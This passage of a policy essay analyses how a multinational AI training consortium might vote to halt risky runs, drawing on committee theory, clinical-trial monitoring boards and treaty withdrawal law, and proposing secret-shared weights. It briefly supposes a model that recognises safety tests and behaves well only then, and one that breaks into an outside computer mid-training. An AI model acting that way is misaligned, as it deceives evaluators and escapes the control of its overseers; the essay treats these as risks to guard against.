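The last column assumes that 5 per cent of runs are dangerous, that a false stop costs one unit and that a missed danger costs 100. For the two-vote rule, the calculation is:

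0.05 × 100 × 0.0038 + 0.95 × 1 × 0.1497 ≈ 0.161

Requiring two votes to stop a run works best, narrowly ahead of requiring three. A simple majority leads to losses about four times as large. A two-thirds rule like the one in the DESCA contract would require five votes to stop a run and would let through more than a third of the dangerous runs. If stopping required a unanimous vote, the council would miss 92 per cent of them.

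When exactly two of the seven governments vote to stop, the run is about 99 per cent likely to be safe, because the other five saw nothing wrong. Stopping it is still slightly better, since a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 units by continuing is worse than the near-certain loss of one unit by stopping.

The answer depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false stop:

| Cost of a missed danger, if a false stop costs 1 | Best rule |
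|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4.5 | Four votes to stop |
| 4.5 to 94 | Three votes |
| 94 to 1,980 | Two votes |
| 1,980 to 41,600 | One vote |
| More than 41,600 | Do not train the model |

Governments can therefore agree on all the evidence and still want different rules. One that fears a global catastrophe might put the cost above 41,600 and oppose the run altogether. Another might believe that a halt would give a careless rival the lead, which would make false stops more harmful, and so prefer a threshold of three or four votes. The best threshold also depends on the starting estimate of danger. If only 1 per cent of runs were dangerous, three votes would be best at a cost of 100.

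*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes the same trade-off in committees that approve projects. In its terms, a run that any two of seven governments can stop is a project that needs six approvals. Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more than a majority if the expected loss from bad projects exceeds the expected gain from good ones and members are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. Both conditions hold in this example.

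Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but less than one more for each added member. If all 33 governments eligible for the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory joined, the best rule in this model would be 12 votes to stop. Keeping the threshold at two would halt 86 per cent of safe runs. Better judgement can also raise the best threshold. If each of the seven governments voted to stop 90 per cent of dangerous runs and 5 per cent of safe ones, the best threshold would be three votes.

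### Why one veto is too few

Under the one-vote rule, the council halts 52 per cent of safe runs even though each government is wrong about only 10 per cent of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any member of a group can take an action alone, the member who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. In their model, a harmful action has a value of −1, and each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent.

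This is called the unilateralist's curse. It applies equally when any member can block an action that needs everyone's cooperation, and it can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased.

If every government in a consortium can veto a training run, the most worried one decides whether it stops. Any competing developer can still build the dangerous model, so the least worried developer decides whether it gets built. AI development can have both problems at once, because giving every member a veto would cause many more halts in the consortium without making its least careful rival any more careful.

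Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, because a few extreme judgements cannot determine the result. That works well when both errors do about equal harm, but it sets too high a bar for stopping when missing a danger does 100 times as much harm as stopping needlessly. They also suggest that a member who could act alone should first consider what everyone else's disagreement implies. The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that the unilateralist's curse does not apply equally to all agents.

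This reasoning can defeat the purpose of a veto. Suppose a government sees signs of danger. Its veto changes the outcome only if the other six approve. If they do, and are judging honestly, the chance of danger is only about 0.05 per cent, so the government may approve the run despite its own evidence. But the other governments may be suppressing their doubts for the same reason.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) found this problem in a model of juries that must convict unanimously. The rule is meant to protect the innocent, but strategic voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals more likely. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) showed that when members share the same goals, always voting according to their own evidence is rational only if the group uses the best possible threshold. This is another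 advantage of the two-vote rule in the example with seven governments.

Another objection is that people who defied their colleagues have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Ellsberg's example is a good reason to protect employees who publish a warning or refuse to work on a run. It is a weaker reason to give each government a veto, because a warning, unlike a veto, leaves the decision to others.

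### Which vetoes make a difference

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for anyone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) argues that policy becomes harder to change with more veto players or as their aims grow further apart. His example is the European Union, where every government could once block a law in the Council of Ministers. After the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting, the members passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

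Whether policy should be hard to change depends on what one thinks of the status quo. For a training run, the status quo is the default outcome, which is what happens if the members don't reach a decision. A consortium therefore has to choose the default before it can know whether adding another veto would make the run safer or more dangerous.

Adding a veto may also have no effect. Tsebelis shows that a new veto player changes nothing if its position lies between those of the existing ones, because it will accept any change they all accept. A safety committee that shared the council's priorities could therefore have a formal veto and never use it.

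*Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability* (2008) disputes the idea that having many veto players must make a system slow to adapt. Parties that deal with each other repeatedly may learn to cooperate, and more veto players might even help the system adapt. The space station partners have had decades to learn to cooperate, and they did agree on several precautions against the leak. A new AI consortium might have only a few months before its first hard decision.

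### One report, several motives and many votes

The model's most doubtful assumption is that governments judge independently. In practice, they would probably all read the same test report from the laboratory.

Suppose the report is misleading for one in five dangerous runs, perhaps because the model recognised the tests and behaved well. Each government then votes to stop only 10 per cent of those runs, but 85 per cent of the other dangerous ones. Each still votes to stop 70 per cent of dangerous runs on average, but the two-vote rule now stops only 83 per cent of them, down from 99.6 per cent. The average loss is 0.97 with one vote, 0.99 with two and 1.00 with three, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. Cancelling every run would give a slightly lower average loss of 0.95.

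Adding governments would not solve this. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. A consortium would gain more from a second team running different tests than from a perfect voting rule. The second team would need access to the model, which would increase the risk of the model being stolen.

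Governments may also vote for reasons unrelated to danger. If two of the seven always vote to continue because they want to catch up with the United States and China, the two-vote rule still stops 97 per cent of dangerous runs in the original model. One government that always votes to stop raises the share of safe runs halted from 15 to 47 per cent, because only one other government then has to vote to stop by mistake. A low threshold is therefore more vulnerable to a member that wants to delay training, for instance to protect one of its own companies, than to members that are too eager to continue.

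A unanimous vote can be suspicious too. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that when someone may have captured the judges, a unanimous verdict looks much the same whether they are honest or not. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Few consortia would adopt such a rule, but a 7–0 vote to continue a controversial run would be a good reason to check whether all seven relied on one source.

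Repeated votes also make it more likely that the council will halt a safe run. If it votes ten times during a run and judges afresh each time, the two-vote rule will halt 80 per cent of safe runs at least once. With three votes the figure is 23 per cent, and with four it is under 3 per cent. Ten votes also give the council ten chances to notice a danger, so it could set a higher threshold if the danger were visible from the start, but not if it appeared only near the end.

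In reality, a government that has just approved a run will probably approve it again on similar evidence, so the false stops would accumulate more slowly. But a government that lost the last vote might keep calling new votes until another government changes sides.

### Boards that decide when to stop a clinical trial

Medical researchers have dealt with repeated decisions since at least the 1960s, when some clinical trials began to use data monitoring committees. These small groups of experts look at the results while a trial is running and advise whether to stop it. They are often the only people who can see which treatment is doing better.

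Checking the data more often makes false alarms more likely. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* examines experiments designed to have a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference that does not exist. Stopping as soon as an ordinary test found a difference raised that chance to more than 8 per cent with two checks and about 11 per cent with four. Four separate tests would have raised it to almost 19 per cent, but repeated checks raise it less because each one includes the earlier data.

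Researchers deal with this by setting stricter limits before the trial starts. Under one common method, O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, the committee needs very strong evidence to stop early and somewhat weaker evidence later. For example, *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial* describes a study of antibiotics in premature babies with two reviews before the final analysis. At the first review, a worse result in one group meets the limit for stopping only if chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 4,000 trials. The trial's board can also recommend stopping for a safety problem nobody anticipated.

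The same pattern might suit a training run. Early on, there is little evidence and the model can do little harm. As the run continues, evidence accumulates and the model becomes more capable, so it makes sense to stop on weaker signs of danger.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends in its draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), that each of these committees have a written charter, ideally before the first patient joins, that sets out its questions, meetings and possible recommendations. The FDA also says that stopping a trial for harm usually requires less proof than stopping it because a treatment works. In its 2006 guidance, it explains that the statistical limits guide the committee without binding it, since other results may complicate the decision.

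A clinical trial's monitoring committee can have as few as three members. The FDA recommends excluding the trial's investigators and anyone with a serious financial interest in the result. It also warns that people with strong views on the treatments may be unable to judge the data fairly. Applied strictly to AI, this advice would exclude many of the people who know most about dangerous models.

Unlike a council of governments, a board like this would have no national interests to defend, and its members could examine the evidence in more detail than a minister could. Limits set in advance would also make it harder to explain away a bad result once the consortium had spent most of the money.

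But a trial committee can compare treated and untreated patients and count the harm in each group. A training run has no comparison group, and the feared harm may be a single event that has never happened. An AI board would have to base its limits on warning signs, such as a confirmed break-in to an outside computer or a failure of the monitoring system. It could also set numerical limits on behaviour in tests, but these would not protect anyone if the model recognised the tests.

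A committee might also be too slow. The FDA draft says a committee may be impractical for a short trial and suggests planned pauses, such as one before each increase in dose. The equivalent for AI would be a pause before each increase in a model's capabilities or access to the outside world.

Finally, a trial committee only makes recommendations, and the company or institution running the trial decides. A consortium could give its board more power by having its board's orders to halt take effect at once and stand unless nearly all the governments vote to lift them.

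### Rules for stopping and restarting

The seven-government consortium could combine these ideas as follows. The thresholds are based on the invented figures above and would change with better estimates.

| Decision | Who can make it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The safety officer alone | Up to 72 hours |
| Short pause | Any two governments | Up to 14 days |
| Full halt | Any three governments, or the independent board if the run crosses a limit set in advance | Until a restart vote |
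| Continuation approval | Five governments | Until the next of four hold points |
| Restart after a full halt | Six governments, after a report from the board | Until the next hold point |
| Refusal on safety grounds | An outside regulator | Until the regulator consents |

The safety officer would save a checkpoint and stop the run without asking anyone. Idling 100,000 chips for 72 hours, at $2 an hour each, would cost $14.4 million. If that is a twentieth of the cost of a full halt, a missed danger would cost 2,000 times as much as a false stop, instead of 100 times, and one vote would be enough in the model.

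This rule is weak because it depends on one person's courage. An officer employed by the laboratory may hesitate to stop a run that hundreds of colleagues have worked on, especially after an earlier false alarm. The council could appoint the officer and forbid the laboratory to dismiss him or her, but that would not remove the social pressure. Giving the same power to several people on each shift would help, but it would also lead to more false stops.

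After 72 hours, the run would resume unless two governments wanted more time. Their 14-day pause would cost about $67 million and give the board time to investigate. Requiring two governments to agree prevents any single member from using pauses as a bargaining tool, but two allies could still threaten a pause before every important stage to demand a larger share of the computing time. The consortium could allow them only one pause per stage unless the board confirmed that they had new evidence. This limit would also prevent a second pause by two governments that were right about the danger but had no new evidence.

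A longer stop would require a third government to join the first two, or the run to cross one of the board's limits. The threshold is higher because members can call a vote at any time. Some runs would continue despite dangers that only two governments recognised, but those two could try again at the next hold point.

The four hold points might come before pretraining, before reinforcement learning, before staff use the model and before release. A government that did not vote would count as not approving. Requiring six approvals each time would block 48 per cent of safe runs at least once, compared with 10 per cent if five were enough. Requiring five would give the lowest average loss, even if a danger became visible only at the last hold point.

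Hold points miss dangers that appear between them, and they may also become a formality. An AI consortium would have spent most of its computing budget before the vote on release, just as ITER already had its modules in the pit, so refusing would be harder. The consortium could reduce the pressure to approve by setting money aside for a second attempt.

Restarting after a full halt would require six approvals, one more than at an ordinary hold point. If exactly three of the seven governments have voted to stop, the model gives an 18 per cent chance of danger, up from the original 5 per cent. If the governments then examined new and independent evidence, requiring six approvals would be the best rule for restarting.

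Under this rule, two governments could make a pause permanent by never agreeing to restart. A halt can also drag on even if nobody refuses to restart, as it has for the American virus researchers whose work stopped in 2025. The consortium should therefore publish its conditions for restarting within days of a halt and set a date for the board's report and the vote. But a deadline cannot make governments agree, so those who think false stops are very expensive have good reason to prefer five approvals.

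If all seven governments wanted to continue a dangerous run, no voting rule would stop it, but the outside regulator could. To do so, it would need a separate budget, the legal power to refuse consent and no responsibility for making the project succeed. Otherwise it would change nothing, like some veto players in Tsebelis's theory.

A regulator would add another source of false stops, and it might refuse consent for years. If it belonged to the host state, the other governments would have to accept that one country's officials could halt their project. It might also lack the expertise to object, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. France's nuclear regulator could challenge ITER's radiation maps and structural calculations because it had engineers to check them. An AI regulator without its own testers would have to rely on the same laboratory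 report as the seven governments.

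## What happens when a member leaves after a vote to stop

Even a well-equipped regulator would have little power over a government that left the consortium and took a copy of the model home. A country that leaves ITER or the space station cannot take a working machine with it, but one that leaves an AI project can take a checkpoint and the training code. Staff on loan to the laboratory would also go home knowing which methods had worked.

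A country that leaves a fusion project also takes knowledge with it, but it would need many years and billions of euros to build another reactor with that knowledge. A government with a recent checkpoint needs only enough chips to finish the training run.

### Why treaties let members leave

In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 per cent, had lost a member through withdrawal. Some withdrawals were routine, such as those made to replace an old treaty with a revised one.

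Agreements give members the right to leave much more often than members use it. Barbara Koremenos's *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) found that 70 per cent of a random sample of agreements had withdrawal provisions. Nineteen per cent had an escape clause, which lets a country set aside some obligations without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date.

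Governments want withdrawal clauses because they cannot predict how an agreement will turn out. Helfer argues that an easy exit encourages more countries to join and lets them accept deeper commitments. But members have less reason to invest in a project if their partners may leave at short notice. Very strict exit rules may also keep countries from joining, or lead them to break the treaty when obeying it becomes too burdensome.

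Exit clauses are more common in international organisations that can outvote a member. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans compared 264 organisations founded since the Second World War. Exit clauses appeared in 41 per cent of those that decided unanimously, 57 per cent of those with majority voting and 77 per cent of those with weighted voting. They argue that a country without a veto wants some other protection before it joins. Members of an AI consortium would probably also want an exit clause if the others could outvote them.

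Some countries have left international bodies after losing a vote over whether to stop an activity. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Iceland left ten years later and, as Helfer describes, set up a rival organisation with other pro-whaling countries. Iceland rejoined the commission in 2002 with a reservation to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

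### North Korea's three months' notice

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and claimed that its exit would take effect the next day, because it had suspended an earlier notice, given in 1993, with one day left. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

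The treaty promises its members access to civilian nuclear technology if they give up nuclear weapons. North Korea left with a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. International inspectors had monitored these until North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002. North Korea had built the reactor largely by itself, so membership does not explain the whole programme. But the United States had helped to pack the rods safely into canisters, under a 1994 agreement meant to keep North Korea in the treaty. The withdrawal clause did not require North Korea to give up what it had gained as a member or to keep those gains under inspection.

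*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes this as a general difficulty in arms control. Negotiators want lasting results, but they need withdrawal clauses to win support at home, and a country can use those clauses to leave and undo what the agreement achieved. With AI, the reversal could be faster and harder to see, because a government can copy a checkpoint in private. North Korea had to process its fuel rods in a large plant that satellites could watch.

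### Seven members and 40,000 chips

Suppose a consortium of seven governments has 100,000 chips, of which 40,000 are in one member's country. A training run should take 90 days. After 60 days the model breaks into an outside computer, and the members vote 5–2 to halt the run. The country with the 40,000 chips, which wanted to continue, gives notice on 1 March that it is leaving and keeps a copy of the latest checkpoint.

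The consortium needed another 30 days. If the departing member's chips work just as efficiently by themselves, it needs:

100,000 × 30 / 40,000 = 75 days

It could therefore finish the model in the middle of May. The table applies the exit terms of ITER and the space station.

| | ITER-type terms | Space-station-type terms |
|---|---|---|
| When the member is free | After 22 months, on 31 December of the following year, if the ten-year ban on leaving has expired | After 12 months, on 1 March of the following year |
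| Who holds the weights | The consortium owns them, but the member has a copy and a lasting licence for research | The member has a copy in a data centre it owns and controls; ownership of the weights is unclear |
| Who pays | The member owes its full share of construction and, once the project is operating, of the cost of closing it down | Each member pays for its own equipment, and there is no exit fee |

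Under the intellectual property annex to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), the organisation owns what it invents but must license it to every member for fusion research. The licences are free and irrevocable, and a member that withdraws keeps them. These terms suit a project whose members want fusion knowledge to spread. But if the same terms covered a model's weights, a departing member could claim a permanent right to use the model that the others had voted to halt.

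The other six could reply that, under the ITER treaty, a member's existing obligations survive its withdrawal, and that the halt was one of them. A tribunal would then have to choose between the licence and the halt. The ITER treaty also bars the host from ever leaving, so the notice would have no legal effect if this country were the consortium's host.

The space station's rules on data are stricter. In the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, a partner can mark technical data so that others may use it only for their work on the station, and this restriction still applies after a partner withdraws. Under a similar rule, members of an AI consortium could mark the code and training data they supplied. But the rule covers data that one partner transfers to another, so it might not apply to weights that the members had produced together, partly on the departing country's own chips.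 If the consortium's treaty called those chips essential, as the station's treaty calls Canada's contribution, the country would also have to keep them available to the project's lead partner.

Under either set of terms, the country would still be a member in May. Finishing the model would violate the halt, but the notice period alone would not prevent the country from finishing it.

### Tying the exit to the halt

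Few governments would accept a ten-year ban on leaving an AI project, because the technology could change completely in that time. A ban that applied only during a halt would be easier to accept. Helfer describes a precedent in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, under which a country that gives notice of withdrawal while it is fighting remains bound until peace returns and prisoners and other protected people have been released. An AI treaty could delay any exit until the members had lifted the halt, with a limit of perhaps two years so that a deadlock could not bind a member indefinitely.

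To discourage members from leaving early, the consortium could require each one to pay a large deposit, which it would forfeit if it left. A rich government might still leave if it decided that the model was worth more than the deposit. A deposit large enough to deter rich governments could keep poorer countries from joining, unless deposits depended on national income.

The notice period should also be longer than a training run. Three months, as in the nuclear treaty, would barely cover the 75 days in the example. A year would give the other members time to move equipment and negotiate. Helfer mentions that the United States once gave notice of leaving a treaty on airline liability, then cancelled the notice after getting the changes it wanted. A year would also make the checkpoint less valuable as other developers caught up.

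*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) argues that a long notice period can attract members, because it protects them from a partner's sudden departure while leaving them free to go. But a member can copy the model's weights before it gives notice, so a year's notice is useful only if something else keeps the model out of that member's reach.

### A duty that outlasts membership

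Daßler and colleagues point out that a country that leaves the International Criminal Court cannot escape cases already under way. Similarly, a consortium could bar a former member from resuming training from a halted run's checkpoints, or using them to build another model, until the consortium's conditions for restarting were met.

This would turn a lawful exit followed by more training into a breach of the treaty. Helfer argues that leaving lawfully usually harms a country's reputation less than breaking its promises does. Still, Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawal harms a country's relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. A breach would probably do more harm, and it would give the other members a legal basis for claiming damages.

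Inspectors could visit the former member's data centres and examine records of how its chips had been used. But if the government started again from scratch, with the same methods and a slightly different design, inspectors would have trouble deciding whether this was a new run or the old one. A broader duty covering any similar model would cover such a restart, but hardly any government would join a consortium if a single vote could bar it from advanced AI indefinitely. A duty limited to the halted run's checkpoints would deter few countries from joining, and a departing member would still lose the two months of training in the example.

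### Weights that no member can unlock alone

A more direct approach is to make sure nobody can leave with a usable copy of the model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a more detailed version of the "Intelsat for AGI" plan, proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among nine founding members. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the weights. The main purpose is to keep the United States, which would host half the computing, from taking over the project.

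Cryptographers have a method for this called secret sharing. Suppose any five of seven members should be able to unlock the weights. The consortium hides the key, *s*, in a curve whose other coefficients are random:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴

Each member receives one point on the curve. Five points are enough to work out the curve and therefore the key. With suitable arithmetic, four points reveal nothing about the key, because every possible key still fits them. A member that leaves with only its own point cannot unlock the model file, and any three members can keep the model locked by refusing to cooperate.

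The number of shares needed must suit the voting rules. If unlocking took six members, to match the six votes proposed earlier for restarting a halted run, one departure would give each remaining member a veto. So the others would have to issue themselves new shares as soon as a member gave notice.

This clause needs no tribunal because it is enforced mathematically, but it protects a stored model much better than one in training. Chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form to do their calculations, so the country hosting the chips might copy the weights during the run. Specialised hardware could make copying harder, but international agreements cannot yet rely on it. The consortium could also split the model between countries so that no site ever had all of it, but the sites would then have to exchange data constantly, which would slow training.

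Small members would have good reason to welcome shared custody, since it protects them from the largest member. The country with the most chips would give up the most and might refuse to join on these terms.

### Cutting off the chips

Forethought proposes letting members buy the most advanced chips and cutting off AI-related trade with countries that train large models without permission. The consortium could likewise cut off a member that left to continue a halted run. This threat works best against countries with few chips of their own, which are also the least able to continue the run alone.

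In the example, the departing country would lose access to 60,000 chips in other countries. The remaining work would then take 75 days instead of 30, which is a weak deterrent. If each member hosted only a seventh of the chips, the same work would take 210 days. Spreading the chips out before the run may therefore protect a halt better than punishing a member after it leaves. But it would also raise costs and disappoint any country that joined to host a large data centre. Forethought wants half the computing in the United States partly because it doubts that the United States would join otherwise.

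The plan also includes kill switches, which would let the leaders of any founding country shut down the project's data centres. A switch could stop the 40,000 chips at once, unless the host had disconnected it. However, a single mistaken government could also halt everyone's work.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would have 52 per cent of the votes. Enforcing the treaty would take two-thirds, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. The draft also has no withdrawal clause, and Koremenos notes in *The Continent of International Law* that international law generally presumes members may not leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal. An American exit might therefore be unlawful but go unpunished.

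### Leaving a project that will not stop

All these clauses are written as if the departing member were the reckless one, but it could just as well be the only government that wants to stop. If the others outvoted it, a strict exit rule would force it to keep paying for a training run that it considered dangerous. If it were free to leave, it could at least withdraw its money, staff and chips.

The threat of leaving might also change the other members' minds. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026) finds that withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate change after other strategies have failed. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1980s, and returned to each after it had changed. A government supplying a tenth of the computing would have less influence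 than the United States had, but if it left, the public would still learn that an insider thought the project unsafe.

Helfer quotes another legal scholar, Paul Stephan, who asks how to tell a principled withdrawal from an attempt to take benefits created for everyone. A consortium could avoid judging motives by looking at what the member takes with it. A government that surrendered its copies of the weights, returned its share of the key and admitted inspectors could leave within 30 days. Any other government would have to serve the full notice period and would remain bound by the halt after leaving.

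Inspectors could not prove that a departing government had kept no hidden copy of the model. But a government that left because it was afraid of the model would have little reason to keep a copy, and this rule would let that government leave quickly.

A member's departure could still make the project more dangerous. Suppose three of the seven governments are worried, which is just enough to order a full halt under the rules proposed earlier. If one of them leaves in protest, the other two can order only a short pause. The treaty could prevent this by continuing to count the departing member's vote for a halt until the run reaches its next hold point.
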